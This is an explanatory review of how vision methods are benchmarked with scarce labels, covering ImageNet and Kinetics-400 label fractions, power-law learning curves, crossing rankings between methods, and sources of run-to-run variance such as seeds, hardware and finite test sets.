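# Comparing vision methods when labelled data is scarce: ranking stability and run-to-run variance

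## Methods, runs and label fractions

Image classification assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and video classification does the same for short clips, usually of people doing something. Researchers compare learning methods for these tasks on benchmarks, which are public datasets with an agreed way of scoring. Most published rankings come from training with every available label. But labels are expensive because people have to look at the examples one by one, and the method that performs best with plentiful labels may not be the best with only a few per category. Researchers therefore also run the benchmarks with 10% or 1% of the labels. Scores vary from one training run to the next, even when only the random numbers change, and many papers report a single run or a handful.

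### Benchmarks and top-1 accuracy

A benchmark splits its examples into a training set, which the method learns from, and a test set, which should be held back until the final evaluation. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test examples for which the model's highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

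The standard image benchmark is the 1,000-class part of ImageNet, which was used in a yearly competition from 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how the organisers collected pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check each one. When they rechecked 1,500 test images, they found five wrong labels. Since 2012 the dataset has had 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Every group trained on the same pictures and was scored on the same hidden test set, which, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), made network designs comparable on a new scale. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers ended the classification contest. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception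 Crop* (2026) still calls the dataset the standard for training and evaluating vision models, and lists wrong labels and pictures that show several classes among its flaws.

The organisers have not released the labels of the 100,000 test images, and their server accepts two submissions per user per week, according to TensorFlow's documentation. Researchers mostly use the 50,000 validation images as the test set instead, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments. A lead of 0.1 percentage points on that set means 50 more images classified correctly.

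Kinetics-400 serves the same purpose for video. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, in 400 classes of human action such as playing the violin or mowing a lawn. Each class had 250 to 1,000 training clips, 50 validation clips and 100 test clips. The dataset has shrunk as videos disappear from YouTube. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, found that the average class had fallen from 766 clips in total to 683 by October 2020. *VideoSEMA* (2026) gives the current size as around 240,000 training and 20,000 validation clips. Two laboratories reporting Kinetics-400 accuracy may therefore have used slightly different clips. Kay and colleagues recommended top-5 accuracy over top-1 because a clip can show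 more than one of the 400 actions, such as texting while driving, but has only one label. Papers on scarce labels still mostly report top-1.

Comparison tables usually have one row per method, and readers take the order of the rows as a ranking. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) introduces a method called MULAN and compares it with nine others on ImageNet. The table below shows seven of the ten rows, with top-1 accuracy in per cent. In every row but the last, the method first trained its network on ImageNet images without using their labels.

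| Method | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| MULAN | 72.5 | 60.4 |
| ReLIC v2 | 72.4 | 58.1 |
| C-BYOL | 70.5 | 60.6 |
| DINO | 69.0 | 49.1 |
| BYOL | 68.8 | 53.2 |
| SimCLR | 65.6 | 48.3 |
| Supervised, labelled images only | 56.4 | 25.4 |

Each cell holds one number, with no indication of how far it would move if someone repeated the training.

### A trained model and the method behind it

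Each row in a results table names a method, but the score comes from a trained model. A method is the complete procedure: the network's architecture, any pre-training, the loss function that training minimises, the optimiser, and the way the researchers tune the settings. Each full run of the method produces one trained model and one test score. Running it again with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the images, produces another model with another score.

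Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two companies to illustrate the difference between evaluating a classifier and evaluating a learning algorithm. One makes an instrument for classifying blood cells. The instrument contains a single trained classifier, and the company can measure its accuracy on a large enough set of new cells. The other sells an e-mail program that learns to filter each user's junk mail. The program trains a different classifier for every customer, so a test of any one classifier is poor evidence about the rest. Dietterich concluded that a comparison of algorithms has to account for the choice of training data and for randomness inside the algorithm, which means running each algorithm several times and measuring how much the results vary.

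Most vision papers recommend a method that readers will apply to other data with other random numbers, so they need evidence about the method itself. One good measurement of a model is enough for someone who downloads it and uses it unchanged, but it can be mistaken for a finding about the method. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed how often this mistake can occur by comparing a method with itself. They trained 100,000 models of one neural network design on each of seven text-labelling tasks, such as marking which words are names, changing only the random numbers. They assigned half the models to "approach A" and half to an identical approach, paired them off, and applied a standard significance test at the 5% level. A procedure suited to comparing methods would have found a difference in about 5% of pairs,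 but this one found a difference in 10.7% to 34.5%, depending on the task. On one task, the scores of two runs differed by as much as 9 points. The test worked correctly, but it checks whether one model would beat another on fresh examples, and two models from the same method can truly differ in that way. The percentages come from text tasks and do not carry over to images, but the reasoning does.

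Repeating a full run takes a lot of computing time when the method includes pre-training. One pre-training of MULAN took 72 hours on a machine with four graphics processors, so five would take 15 days. Authors often repeat only the last stage, which takes little computing time. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the video pre-training method V-JEPA, trained small classifiers on three random draws of labelled clips and reported the mean and spread. All three draws used the same pre-trained network, so the spread shows how much the choice of clips matters for that network, but not how much a second pre-training would change the score.

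### Making labels scarce

Researchers rarely collect a small dataset for these experiments. They take a large one and hide most of the labels, which involves four decisions.

The first step is to draw the labelled subset. Most ImageNet studies use fixed lists that TensorFlow distributes, with 12,811 images for 1% and 128,116 for 10%. For Kinetics-400, *Multiview Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-supervised Learning from Video* (2021) used 6 and 60 clips per class, and later work has kept this convention.

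| | ImageNet | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 | 400 |
| Training examples | 1,281,167 | about 240,000 |
| Per class, all labels | about 1,300 | about 600 |
| Per class, 10% | about 130 | 60 |
| Per class, 1% | about 13 | 6 |
| Examples usually used for testing | 50,000 | about 20,000 |

A labelled subset can be balanced, with the same number of examples from each class, or it can follow the class proportions of the full set. The choice matters more for Kinetics than for ImageNet. The original Kinetics release has 250 to 1,000 training clips per class, so a proportional 1% draw would leave the smallest classes with two or three clips and the largest with ten. Balancing avoids this, but it requires knowing the labels before choosing the examples, and a project that still has to pay for its labels does not know them. Researchers can also draw the subset once and keep it, as with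 the ImageNet lists, or redraw it for every run, as in the V-JEPA experiment. A fixed list lets everyone compare methods on the same images, but it hides the variation that comes from the choice of subset. In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples that people should label, as in *LabelBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers must also decide what to do with the images whose labels are hidden. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) discards them and trains on random samples of 50%, 25% and 12.5% of ImageNet. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) describes a contest whose training set was about 100 Kinetics clips per class. Work on scarce labels more commonly keeps the remaining images as unlabelled data. A method that scores 60% "with 1% of the labels" has then usually been trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, nearly 1.27 million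 of them without labels. These unlabelled images are unusually helpful because people have already sorted them into exactly the classes used in the test. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, acknowledge that such a well-curated dataset may not reflect real applications.

Researchers usually set the length of training in epochs, or passes through the labelled data. An epoch on a smaller subset has fewer weight updates. Chen and colleagues trained for 60 epochs at 1% of the labels and for 30 at 10% and at 100%, with 1,024 images per update. This gave about 750 updates at 1%, 3,750 at 10% and 37,500 with all labels. A method that needs many updates to converge could do badly at 1% for that reason alone.

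Settings such as the learning rate also need choosing, and the best values change with the label fraction. The MULAN paper reports the best of ten results at each fraction, from five learning rates and two training lengths, measured on the same images used to pick it. *Growing to See* (2026) trains seven classifiers with different learning rates and likewise reports whichever does best on the validation images. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) instead gave all 26 pre-trained models the same typical settings, accepting that their results might differ from those published by each model's developers.

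Only the testing step is the same at every label fraction. The finished model always classifies the full test set, so the score at 1% is computed from as many test images as the score at 100%.

### Four ways of using few labels

The simplest method trains a network from scratch, with random initial weights, on the labelled subset alone, and it performs poorly. On Kinetics-400, the baseline in *Multiview Pseudo-Labeling* reached 5.2% accuracy with 1% of the labels and 39.2% with 10%; random guessing would give 0.25%. *LEViL* (2026), which uses smaller video datasets, treats such results as a lower bound for measuring how much other methods gain. This lower bound depends on the training recipe. Chen and colleagues quote 25.4% for a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, trained on 1% of ImageNet's labels. Their own ResNet-50, trained on the labels alone without strong augmentation (heavy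 random distortion of the training images) or extra regularisation, reached 12.3%. The 2026 MULAN table still lists the 25.4% figure.

Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained network and continues training all or some of its weights on the labelled examples. The pre-training is often self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from the images alone, for example by recognising that two distorted crops come from the same picture. After this kind of pre-training, Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 57.9% accuracy when fine-tuned on 1% of the labels and 68.4% on 10%.

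A linear probe freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Results under the heading "linear evaluation" normally use all of ImageNet's labels, so they measure the quality of the features but don't by themselves predict performance with 13 images per class. Video researchers often replace the linear layer with a small attention-based classifier, as in V-JEPA. Some video studies probe with few labels for reasons other than scarcity. *The TIME Machine* (2026) uses 5% of the clips in Something-Something v2, a dataset of people handling everyday objects, because storing the features of the full set would take terabytes.

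Semi-supervised learning trains on both the labelled and unlabelled examples of a task. Zhang and colleagues describe its two usual ingredients as pseudo-labelling, which uses the model's own confident predictions on unlabelled images as labels, and consistency regularisation, which pushes the model to give similar outputs for similar inputs. On Kinetics-400 with 1% of the labels, *Cross-Model Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Action Recognition* (2021) raised accuracy from 4.4%, for a network trained from scratch, to 17.6%. The approaches can also be combined. Chen and colleagues had a large fine-tuned network label the unlabelled images and trained a ResNet-50 on its predictions, which raised accuracy with 1% of the labels from 57.9% to 73.9%.

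SSL can stand for either self-supervised learning or semi-supervised learning. Many papers also use "semi-supervised learning" for pre-training without labels and then fine-tuning on a few labelled examples, although Marks and colleagues note that the term originally meant using labelled and unlabelled data at the same time.

Anyone choosing a method for a project with few labels needs to know whether the ranking holds at 1% and whether the reported gaps are larger than chance variation between runs. In the ImageNet table, DINO is 0.2 points ahead of BYOL with 10% of the labels but 4.1 points behind with 1%. On Kinetics-400 with 1% of the labels, *Cross-Model Pseudo-Labeling* reports a single score for each method, 17.6% for its own and 17.0% for the earlier multiview one. *Semi-Supervised Action Recognition with Temporal Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to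 0.5 points at the same label fraction.

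## How accuracy grows with labels, and when two methods change places

A learning curve shows a method's test error as a function of the number of labelled examples. Top-1 error is 100% minus top-1 accuracy. A benchmark run at 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels measures three points on each method's curve, and two methods change places if their curves cross between those points. Some papers also use "learning curve" for a different plot, of error against training time.

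### A power law with a floor

Researchers usually describe the curve of an image classifier with a power law plus a constant:

e(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

Here n is the number of labelled images per class and e(n) is the expected test error in per cent. The error floor, a, is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. Some of it is unavoidable because test sets contain wrong labels and ambiguous pictures. The rest comes from limits of the method, such as a network too small for the task. The coefficient b sets the size of the extra error caused by a shortage of labels. The rate c determines how quickly that extra error falls as labels are added. With c = 0.5, four times as many labels halve the extra error and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. With c = 0.3, a hundred times as many labels cut it only to a quarter.

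Theoretical bounds on a classifier's error typically shrink as 1/√n, which corresponds to c = 0.5. Measured rates are often slower. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained ResNets on subsets of ImageNet with 1 to 800 images per class, searching for the best network size for each subset. Top-1 error fell with c ≈ 0.31 and top-5 error with c ≈ 0.49. They fitted no floor because the error was still falling at the largest subset. At c = 0.31, cutting the labels to a tenth roughly doubles the error.

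The power law did not hold for the smallest subsets that Hestness and colleagues tested. With fewer than about 25 images per class, their networks did little better than random guessing. One per cent of ImageNet is below that limit, at 13 images per class. But the limit depends on the training recipe, and Hestness and colleagues had removed weight regularisation. A ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues trained on only the labelled 1% of ImageNet reached 12.3% accuracy, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

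Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, fitted the version with an error floor. For a typical curve on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, they trained 31 models: 16 with 25 images per class, 8 with 50, 4 with 100, 2 with 200 and 1 with 400. They then predicted the error at each size from the other sizes alone. Averaged over 16 kinds of classifier, the predictions were off by 0.5 to 0.9 points at 50 to 400 images per class and by 2.4 points at 25. With fewer than 25 images per class, the error departed from the curve.

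When Hoiem and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, the fitted curve was stable but a, b and c were not. A low floor with a slow rate can fit the same few points almost as well as a high floor with a fast rate, so a table that compares the floors of two methods can mislead. They therefore summarise each curve by its error at the full training size N and its "data-reliance", β = 2bc·N^(−c), which is approximately the number of percentage points by which the error rises when the labels are cut to a quarter. In their hypothetical example, two methods have nearly equal errors on the full data, 25.3% and 25.2%, but data-reliances of 4.6 and 8.4. With a quarter of the labels, their predicted errors are 29.9% and 33.6%.

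The evidence for the power law is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), Viering and Loog criticise studies of deep networks that judged the fit by eye, and note that Hestness and colleagues tested no competing formula. Rates also differ between datasets. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports c ≈ 0.62 for a ResNet trained on 900 to 9,000 plant images, twice the ImageNet figure. Extrapolation can still be useful within one task. On chest X-rays, *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that the slope of the curve at 50 training examples correlated strongly with the classifier's final performance.

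### When two curves cross

Suppose methods A and B have the same rate c, and B has the lower floor. Their errors are equal when

a_A + b_A·n^(−c) = a_B + b_B·n^(−c)

and solving for n gives the crossing point:

n* = [(b_B − b_A) / (a_A − a_B)]^(1/c)

This has a solution only if b_B is larger than b_A. A reversal therefore requires the method with the lower floor to need more labels to get close to it. A method with both the lower floor and the smaller b has the lower error at every training-set size. If the rates differ, the curves can cross up to twice, and they can cross even when the floors are equal.

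Two hypothetical methods have errors A = 20 + 120/√n and B = 15 + 170/√n. The floors differ by 5 and the coefficients by 50, so the curves cross at n* = (50/5)² = 100. The table gives their errors at ImageNet's label fractions.

| Images per class | Label fraction | Error of A | Error of B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% | 53.3 | 62.1 | A, by about 9 points |
| 100 | about 8% | 32.0 | 32.0 | tie |
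| 130 | 10% | 30.5 | 29.9 | B, by 0.6 |
| 1,300 | 100% | 23.3 | 19.7 | B, by 3.6 |

A paper that tested these methods with all the labels and with 10% would report that B won both times, and a reader could easily conclude that B is also better at 1%. The result at 10% is sensitive to small changes in B's floor. If the floor were 16 instead of 15, the crossing would move from 100 to 156 images per class and A would win at 10%. If it were 14, the crossing would fall to 69. The formula also fails when there are very few labels, since it gives B an error of 100% at four images per class and more than 100% below that.

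Two of the curves that Hoiem and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-100 cross. All three methods below use a ResNet-18, a small 18-layer network, and their errors are calculated from the fitted parameters.

| Method | a | b | c | Error at 25 per class | Error at 100 | Error at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 5.7 | 259 | 0.41 | 75.0 | 44.9 | 27.9 |
| Linear probe on ImageNet features | 24.4 | 65 | 0.35 | 45.6 | 37.4 | 32.4 |
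| Fine-tuned from ImageNet | 12.5 | 194 | 0.57 | 43.5 | 26.5 | 18.9 |

The linear probe beats training from scratch by 29 points at 25 images per class but trails it by 4.5 points at 400. The two curves cross at about 215 images per class, well inside the measured range. Fine-tuning beats both at every measured size. Its fitted curve meets the curve for training from scratch at about 4,200 images per class, but that prediction is not very reliable. Hoiem and colleagues consider 1,600 images per class the limit of accurate extrapolation, and the crossing depends on the two curves' floors, the least stable part of the fit.

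### What lowers the floor and what gives a good start

Pre-training helps most when labels are few. In the CIFAR-100 fits, ImageNet pre-training followed by fine-tuning cut the data-reliance from 18.2 to 7.3, because the network already had useful features and needed the labels only to adapt them. A linear probe, which freezes those features, cut it further, to 5.6, but raised the error floor, because more labels cannot correct frozen features. The learning curves for different kinds of pre-training do not always cross. On both CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, Hoiem and colleagues found the same order at all training sizes: supervised pre-training on ImageNet was best, then self-supervised pre-training on ImageNet, supervised pre-training on the scene dataset Places365, and random initial weights.

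Assumptions built into the architecture can also replace labels. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so its design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, compares every patch with every other, and has to learn most of these regularities from data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that vision transformers trained on ImageNet without strong regularisation scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, while those trained on 14 to 300 million images matched or beat the best convolutional networks. In a comparison on subsets of JFT, Google's internal set of 303 million labelled images, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50 when both were trained on 9 million images,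 and better when both were trained on 90 million or more.

The training procedure can shift the number of labels at which two methods change places. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. The smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, then beat a similarly sized ResNet-50 by 1.4 points, although ImageNet's 1.28 million images had seemed too few for a vision transformer.

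Regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training examples, helps most when those examples are few. Data augmentation has a related effect. On Places365, Hoiem and colleagues found that random cropping and flipping had about the same effect as training on 1.8 times as many images. In the formula, this multiplies b by 1.8^(−c), which cuts it by about a quarter when c = 0.5, and does not change the floor.

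Capacity mostly affects the lowest error a network can reach as labels are added. When Hestness and colleagues varied the size of one speech recognition design, a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million weights after about 860 hours. Hoiem and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned networks did not need more data or do badly with little, contrary to what textbooks used to say. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 lowered the error at 400 images per class from 18.9% to 15.0%, and lowered the data-reliance too. They found one crossing related to capacity. Three ResNet-50s that pooled their predictions had a higher error than a single ResNet-50 of double width at 400 images per class, but a lower error when images were few.

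### The conjecture that the order never changes

Other work on image classifiers suggests that crossings should be rare among large networks. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the error curve without changing its rate. Two curves with the same rate and no floor keep a constant ratio and never meet. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could explore architectures on small subsets, as long as the subsets were large enough for the power law to hold.

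In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) turned this idea into an explicit hypothesis. If two sufficiently large architectures are each trained with a well-tuned optimiser on N examples, the one that does better in expectation will also do better in expectation on training sets of any other size drawn from the same source. Both networks must stay well beyond the interpolation threshold, the point at which a network can only just fit all its training examples. A network counts as sufficiently large if doubling its number of weights brings no noticeable improvement.

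The experiments used four datasets: the handwritten digits of MNIST (60,000 training images), the handwritten characters of EMNIST (112,800), the small photographs of CIFAR-10 (50,000) and ImageNet. Subsets ranged from the full training set down to a few examples per class. The architectures included fully connected networks, simple convolutional networks, ResNets and five designs from a public catalogue, chosen to cover a wide range of quality. The ImageNet experiments also included S3TA, an attention-based model that processes an image in several glimpses, because its different built-in assumptions gave it a better chance of breaking the pattern. Each architecture was trained with 30 seeds per subset size on the smaller datasets and 5 on ImageNet.

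Their tuning was more careful than in most comparisons with scarce labels. They chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and subset size, using a held-out tenth of the available examples. Every ImageNet run had the same number of weight updates, about 250,000, regardless of subset size, so methods that converge slowly were not at a disadvantage on small subsets.

Bornschein and colleagues found no pair of architectures whose curves crossed outside their uncertainty bands. They mostly measured cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes, after using held-out examples to correct each network's overconfidence. They report that error rates led to the same conclusions. Large networks also did no harm on tiny training sets. Even with about 2.3 ImageNet images per class, a ResNet-101 with four times the usual number of channels was no worse than the standard one. They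 know of no theoretical argument for the conjecture.

The phrase "outside their uncertainty bands" makes the finding weaker than it sounds. Each band shows the standard deviation across seeds, the spread of single runs. The mean of 30 runs is more than five times as precise as a single run, so two curves could cross in expectation while their bands overlapped throughout. This matters most for similar architectures. On CIFAR-10 the models were closer together and the bands wider, and Bornschein and colleagues say only that the order held within the bands. Their results are good evidence that large gaps between architectures persist, but they leave open whether small ones do.

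### Where a gap is easiest to see

Bornschein and colleagues also asked which training-set size gives the clearest comparison between two architectures. Let Δ be the difference in loss between a trained A and a trained B. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = √(Δ² / Var[Δ])

which is the size of the gap divided by its standard deviation across runs. If the gap between one run of A and one run of B follows a normal distribution, an SNR of 2 means that a single run of each gives the wrong order about 2% of the time. The figure is 16% at an SNR of 1 and 31% at 0.5.

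They found that the SNR was often higher on medium-sized subsets than on the full data. With almost no examples, every network predicts all classes with equal probability and gets the same loss, the logarithm of the number of classes (about 6.9 for ImageNet). With unlimited examples, they expect all sufficiently large and well-trained networks to approach the same irreducible error. The gap between networks is therefore zero at both extremes and widest somewhere between them. The noise shrinks as the subset grows, but part of it comes from random initial weights and does not depend on the number of examples, so on large training sets the gap can shrink faster than the noise. On ImageNet they recommend training on about 128,000 images, 10% of the data, where ResNets needed 4 to 7 times fewer weight updates than on the full set.

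This advice depends on the conjecture because it assumes that the methods rank the same on the subset as on the full data. In the invented example with a crossing, the methods have different floors, so the gap between them does not vanish as labels accumulate. The gap is 3.6 points on the full data and 0.6 at 10%, so the recommended subset is close to the worst size for comparing them.

### Later evidence on the conjecture

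Most comparisons with scarce labels fall outside the conjecture, which covers architectures trained on subsets of one dataset. The swap between DINO and BYOL at 1% of the labels is not a counterexample, because the methods in the ImageNet table above differ in how they pre-train on unlabelled images. The crossing between the linear probe and training from scratch on CIFAR-100 isn't one either, because the probe uses ImageNet features and trains only 51,000 weights. The crossing on JFT comes closer to being a counterexample, since both networks were trained on subsets of the same dataset. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that larger transformers did better on the full 303 million images, so ViT-B/32 was not large enough for the conjecture to apply.

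Research on automatic architecture search offers partial support. *Data Proxy Generation for Fast and Efficient Neural Architecture Search* (2019) trained variants of the small network ResNet-20 on part of CIFAR-10 and compared their accuracies with those from the full data. The correlation was above 0.97 with 10% of the images and 0.922 with a random 5%, but the variant that scored best on the random 5% was not the best on the full data. *ASP* (2023) compared 36 settings of the learning rate and other training options for the same network, and found that the correlation levelled off at a high value with about 30% of the data. Even when the correlation across all candidates is high, the best few can change order, and those are the ones that matter for choosing a method. Even 5% of CIFAR-10 is 250 images per class, about 19 times as many as in 1% of ImageNet.

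Crossings are common among older methods on tabular data. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured the learning curves of standard classifiers, such as decision trees and support vector machines, on 72 curated datasets with 25 repeats per training size. About 14% of the curves were significantly irregular, meaning that the error rose with more data at some point or that the gains did not shrink steadily. The researchers then tested successive halving, which starts all candidates on a small subset, drops the worst and gives the rest more data. It almost always found the best or second-best method when the candidates' curves rarely crossed, but less often when they crossed frequently. The study used default settings and mostly simple models, so these results show how selection on small subsets fails when the conjecture's conditions do not hold.

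The clearest reversal between two image architectures comes from medical images. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) trained convolutional networks on a two-class task, detecting cancer in tissue scans. They used 50 paired seeds with 20 random data splits per seed, and measured accuracy on about 245,000 further images. DenseNet121 beat MobileNetV2 by 2.6 points with 24 training images and by 0.8 points with 80. MobileNetV2 was ahead by 0.9 points with 240 images and by 0.3 with 400. All four differences were statistically significant. With 640 images the gap was 0.06 points, too small to detect with 50 seeds. However, MobileNetV2 is a compact design and may not meet the size condition of the conjecture.

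## Sources of run-to-run variance, and what fewer labels do to them

Eve and colleagues needed 50 paired seeds to measure gaps of a point or less, because scores change from run to run. The causes include randomness in training, the hardware, hyperparameter search, the choice of labelled images and the limited size of the test set. When labels are plentiful, each typically shifts an image classifier's accuracy by a few tenths of a point, but with only a few labelled images per class, the choice of those images can shift it by ten points or more.

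Variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD), is more convenient for combining independent sources because their variances add up and their SDs do not. For example, two such sources with SDs of 3 and 4 points have a combined SD of 5 points.

### Initial weights, data order and augmentation

One seed normally fixes the initial weights, the order of the images and the random augmentations. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured their joint effect by training a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with an SD of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that Picard notes many reviewers would accept as a publishable improvement. With twice the training time, the SD across 500 seeds was still 0.20 points.

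Few researchers deliberately try thousands of seeds, but Picard argues that researchers can search through seeds without meaning to. Each small change to a method during development gives a new random draw, and they keep the versions that score well.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gave each of the three sources its own seed and trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each combination. With 64 epochs of training, varying any one source gave about the same SD as varying all three. For the initial weights alone it was 0.158 points, against 0.160 for all three. Varying one source gave a clearly smaller SD only in short trainings. With 4 epochs, it was 0.38 points for the initial weights alone and 0.45 for all three.

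Training amplifies tiny differences. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed, but multiplied a single weight in one network of each pair by 1.001 at the start. After 128 epochs the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Giving two methods the same initial weights therefore does little to make their scores less noisy if anything else in the training differs.

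Augmentation adds randomness, yet it lowers the variance between runs. Jordan tested two weakened versions of the CIFAR-10 training recipe, one with 80% of the training images removed and one without augmentation. Both changes lowered mean accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with fewer images. Jordan did not find out why.

### Hardware and software

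Two runs with the same seed can still give different models. A graphics processor adds numbers in parallel, in an order that varies. Because it rounds every intermediate result, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Some software libraries also time several versions of an operation at the start of a run and use the fastest, which may differ between runs.

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 16 times with every seed fixed, on the same machine with the same software. In the software configuration with the largest gap between runs, accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a difference of 2.9 points. The SD was 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 when the seeds also varied. The test set had only 2,500 images, which makes scores about twice as noisy as the usual 10,000 would. Of the 901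 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that identically seeded runs could differ. In a sample of 225 conference papers that trained networks, about a fifth repeated their runs to measure the variation.

The effect is smaller on ImageNet. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained ResNet-50 five times under each condition. The SD was 0.10 points with everything left random, 0.10 with only the seeds varying and 0.05 with only the hardware and software varying. Making training fully deterministic added up to 746% to the training time on some processors, a slowdown most laboratories will not accept.

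### Hyperparameter search and resampled data

The search for settings such as the learning rate also adds variance, because repeating it can produce different values. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared this source with the others on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, two text tasks and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source inside training, they drew 200 seeds while holding the other sources fixed. For the settings, they ran 20 independent searches of 200 trials with each of three search algorithms. On average, the choice of settings caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

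Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data caused the most variance between runs. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data. They warn against adding up these contributions because the sources were not independent.

Bouthillier and colleagues drew a new training set for each run and tested on the examples left out of it, so the test set changed too. The resulting spread closely matched what the size of the test set alone would predict. Much of the "data" variance therefore came from the test examples, which are fixed on a benchmark like ImageNet. The result does not show how much the choice of labelled training images matters when there are few of them.

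### The finite test set

Suppose a trained model has a probability p of classifying a new image correctly, and a researcher tests it on m independently drawn images. Its measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of

√(p(1−p)/m)

according to the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The table gives the result in percentage points.

| Accuracy | 10,000 test images | 50,000 test images |
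|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The number of training labels affects this noise only through the accuracy p. The formula gives at most 0.50 points for 10,000 test images and 0.22 for 50,000. On ImageNet, if cutting the labels lowers a method's accuracy from 75% to 60%, this noise rises only from 0.19 to 0.22 points.

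The formula describes how far one model's score may lie from its accuracy on unlimited images of the same kind. Repeated runs on the same test set differ by less. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The formula gives 0.23 points, but the SD between runs was 0.149, so the binomial variance was about 2.5 times too large. Most test images are easy enough for every run to classify correctly, and a few are wrong every time. Only images that some runs get right and others get wrong contribute to the spread. If run after run misclassifies image i with probability εᵢ, and errors on different images are independent, the variance between runs is

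(1/m²) · Σ εᵢ(1−εᵢ)

This predicted an SD of 0.145, close to the measured value.

Jordan then found that a lucky seed mostly suits the particular test images and barely improves the model. When the CIFAR-10 test set was split in half, the best quarter of runs on one half averaged only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited images would have an SD of 0.033 points between runs. For 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the SD was 0.118 points on the validation images and about 0.034 on unlimited images.

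Models from different seeds were therefore nearly equal in quality, but only when the networks were trained to convergence and tested on the same kind of images they were trained on. After 4 epochs of training, the SD was 0.56 on the test set and 0.52 on unlimited images, so some of those models really were better than others. The SD was also larger, at 0.257, for ImageNet networks tested on sketches.

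### Variance in pre-trained vision models

Runs that start from the same pre-trained network differ little when labels are plentiful. Picard fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on all of ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The SDs were 0.08 to 0.11 points, and the gap between the best and worst seed was 0.4 to 0.5 points. SDs reported in 2026 are similar or somewhat larger. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports SDs of 0.12 to 0.38 points over three seeds on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes. *Stranger Things* (2026) fine-tuned the pre-trained vision transformer DINOv3 to recognise objects in photographs with four seeds, and no SD exceeded 0.5 points.

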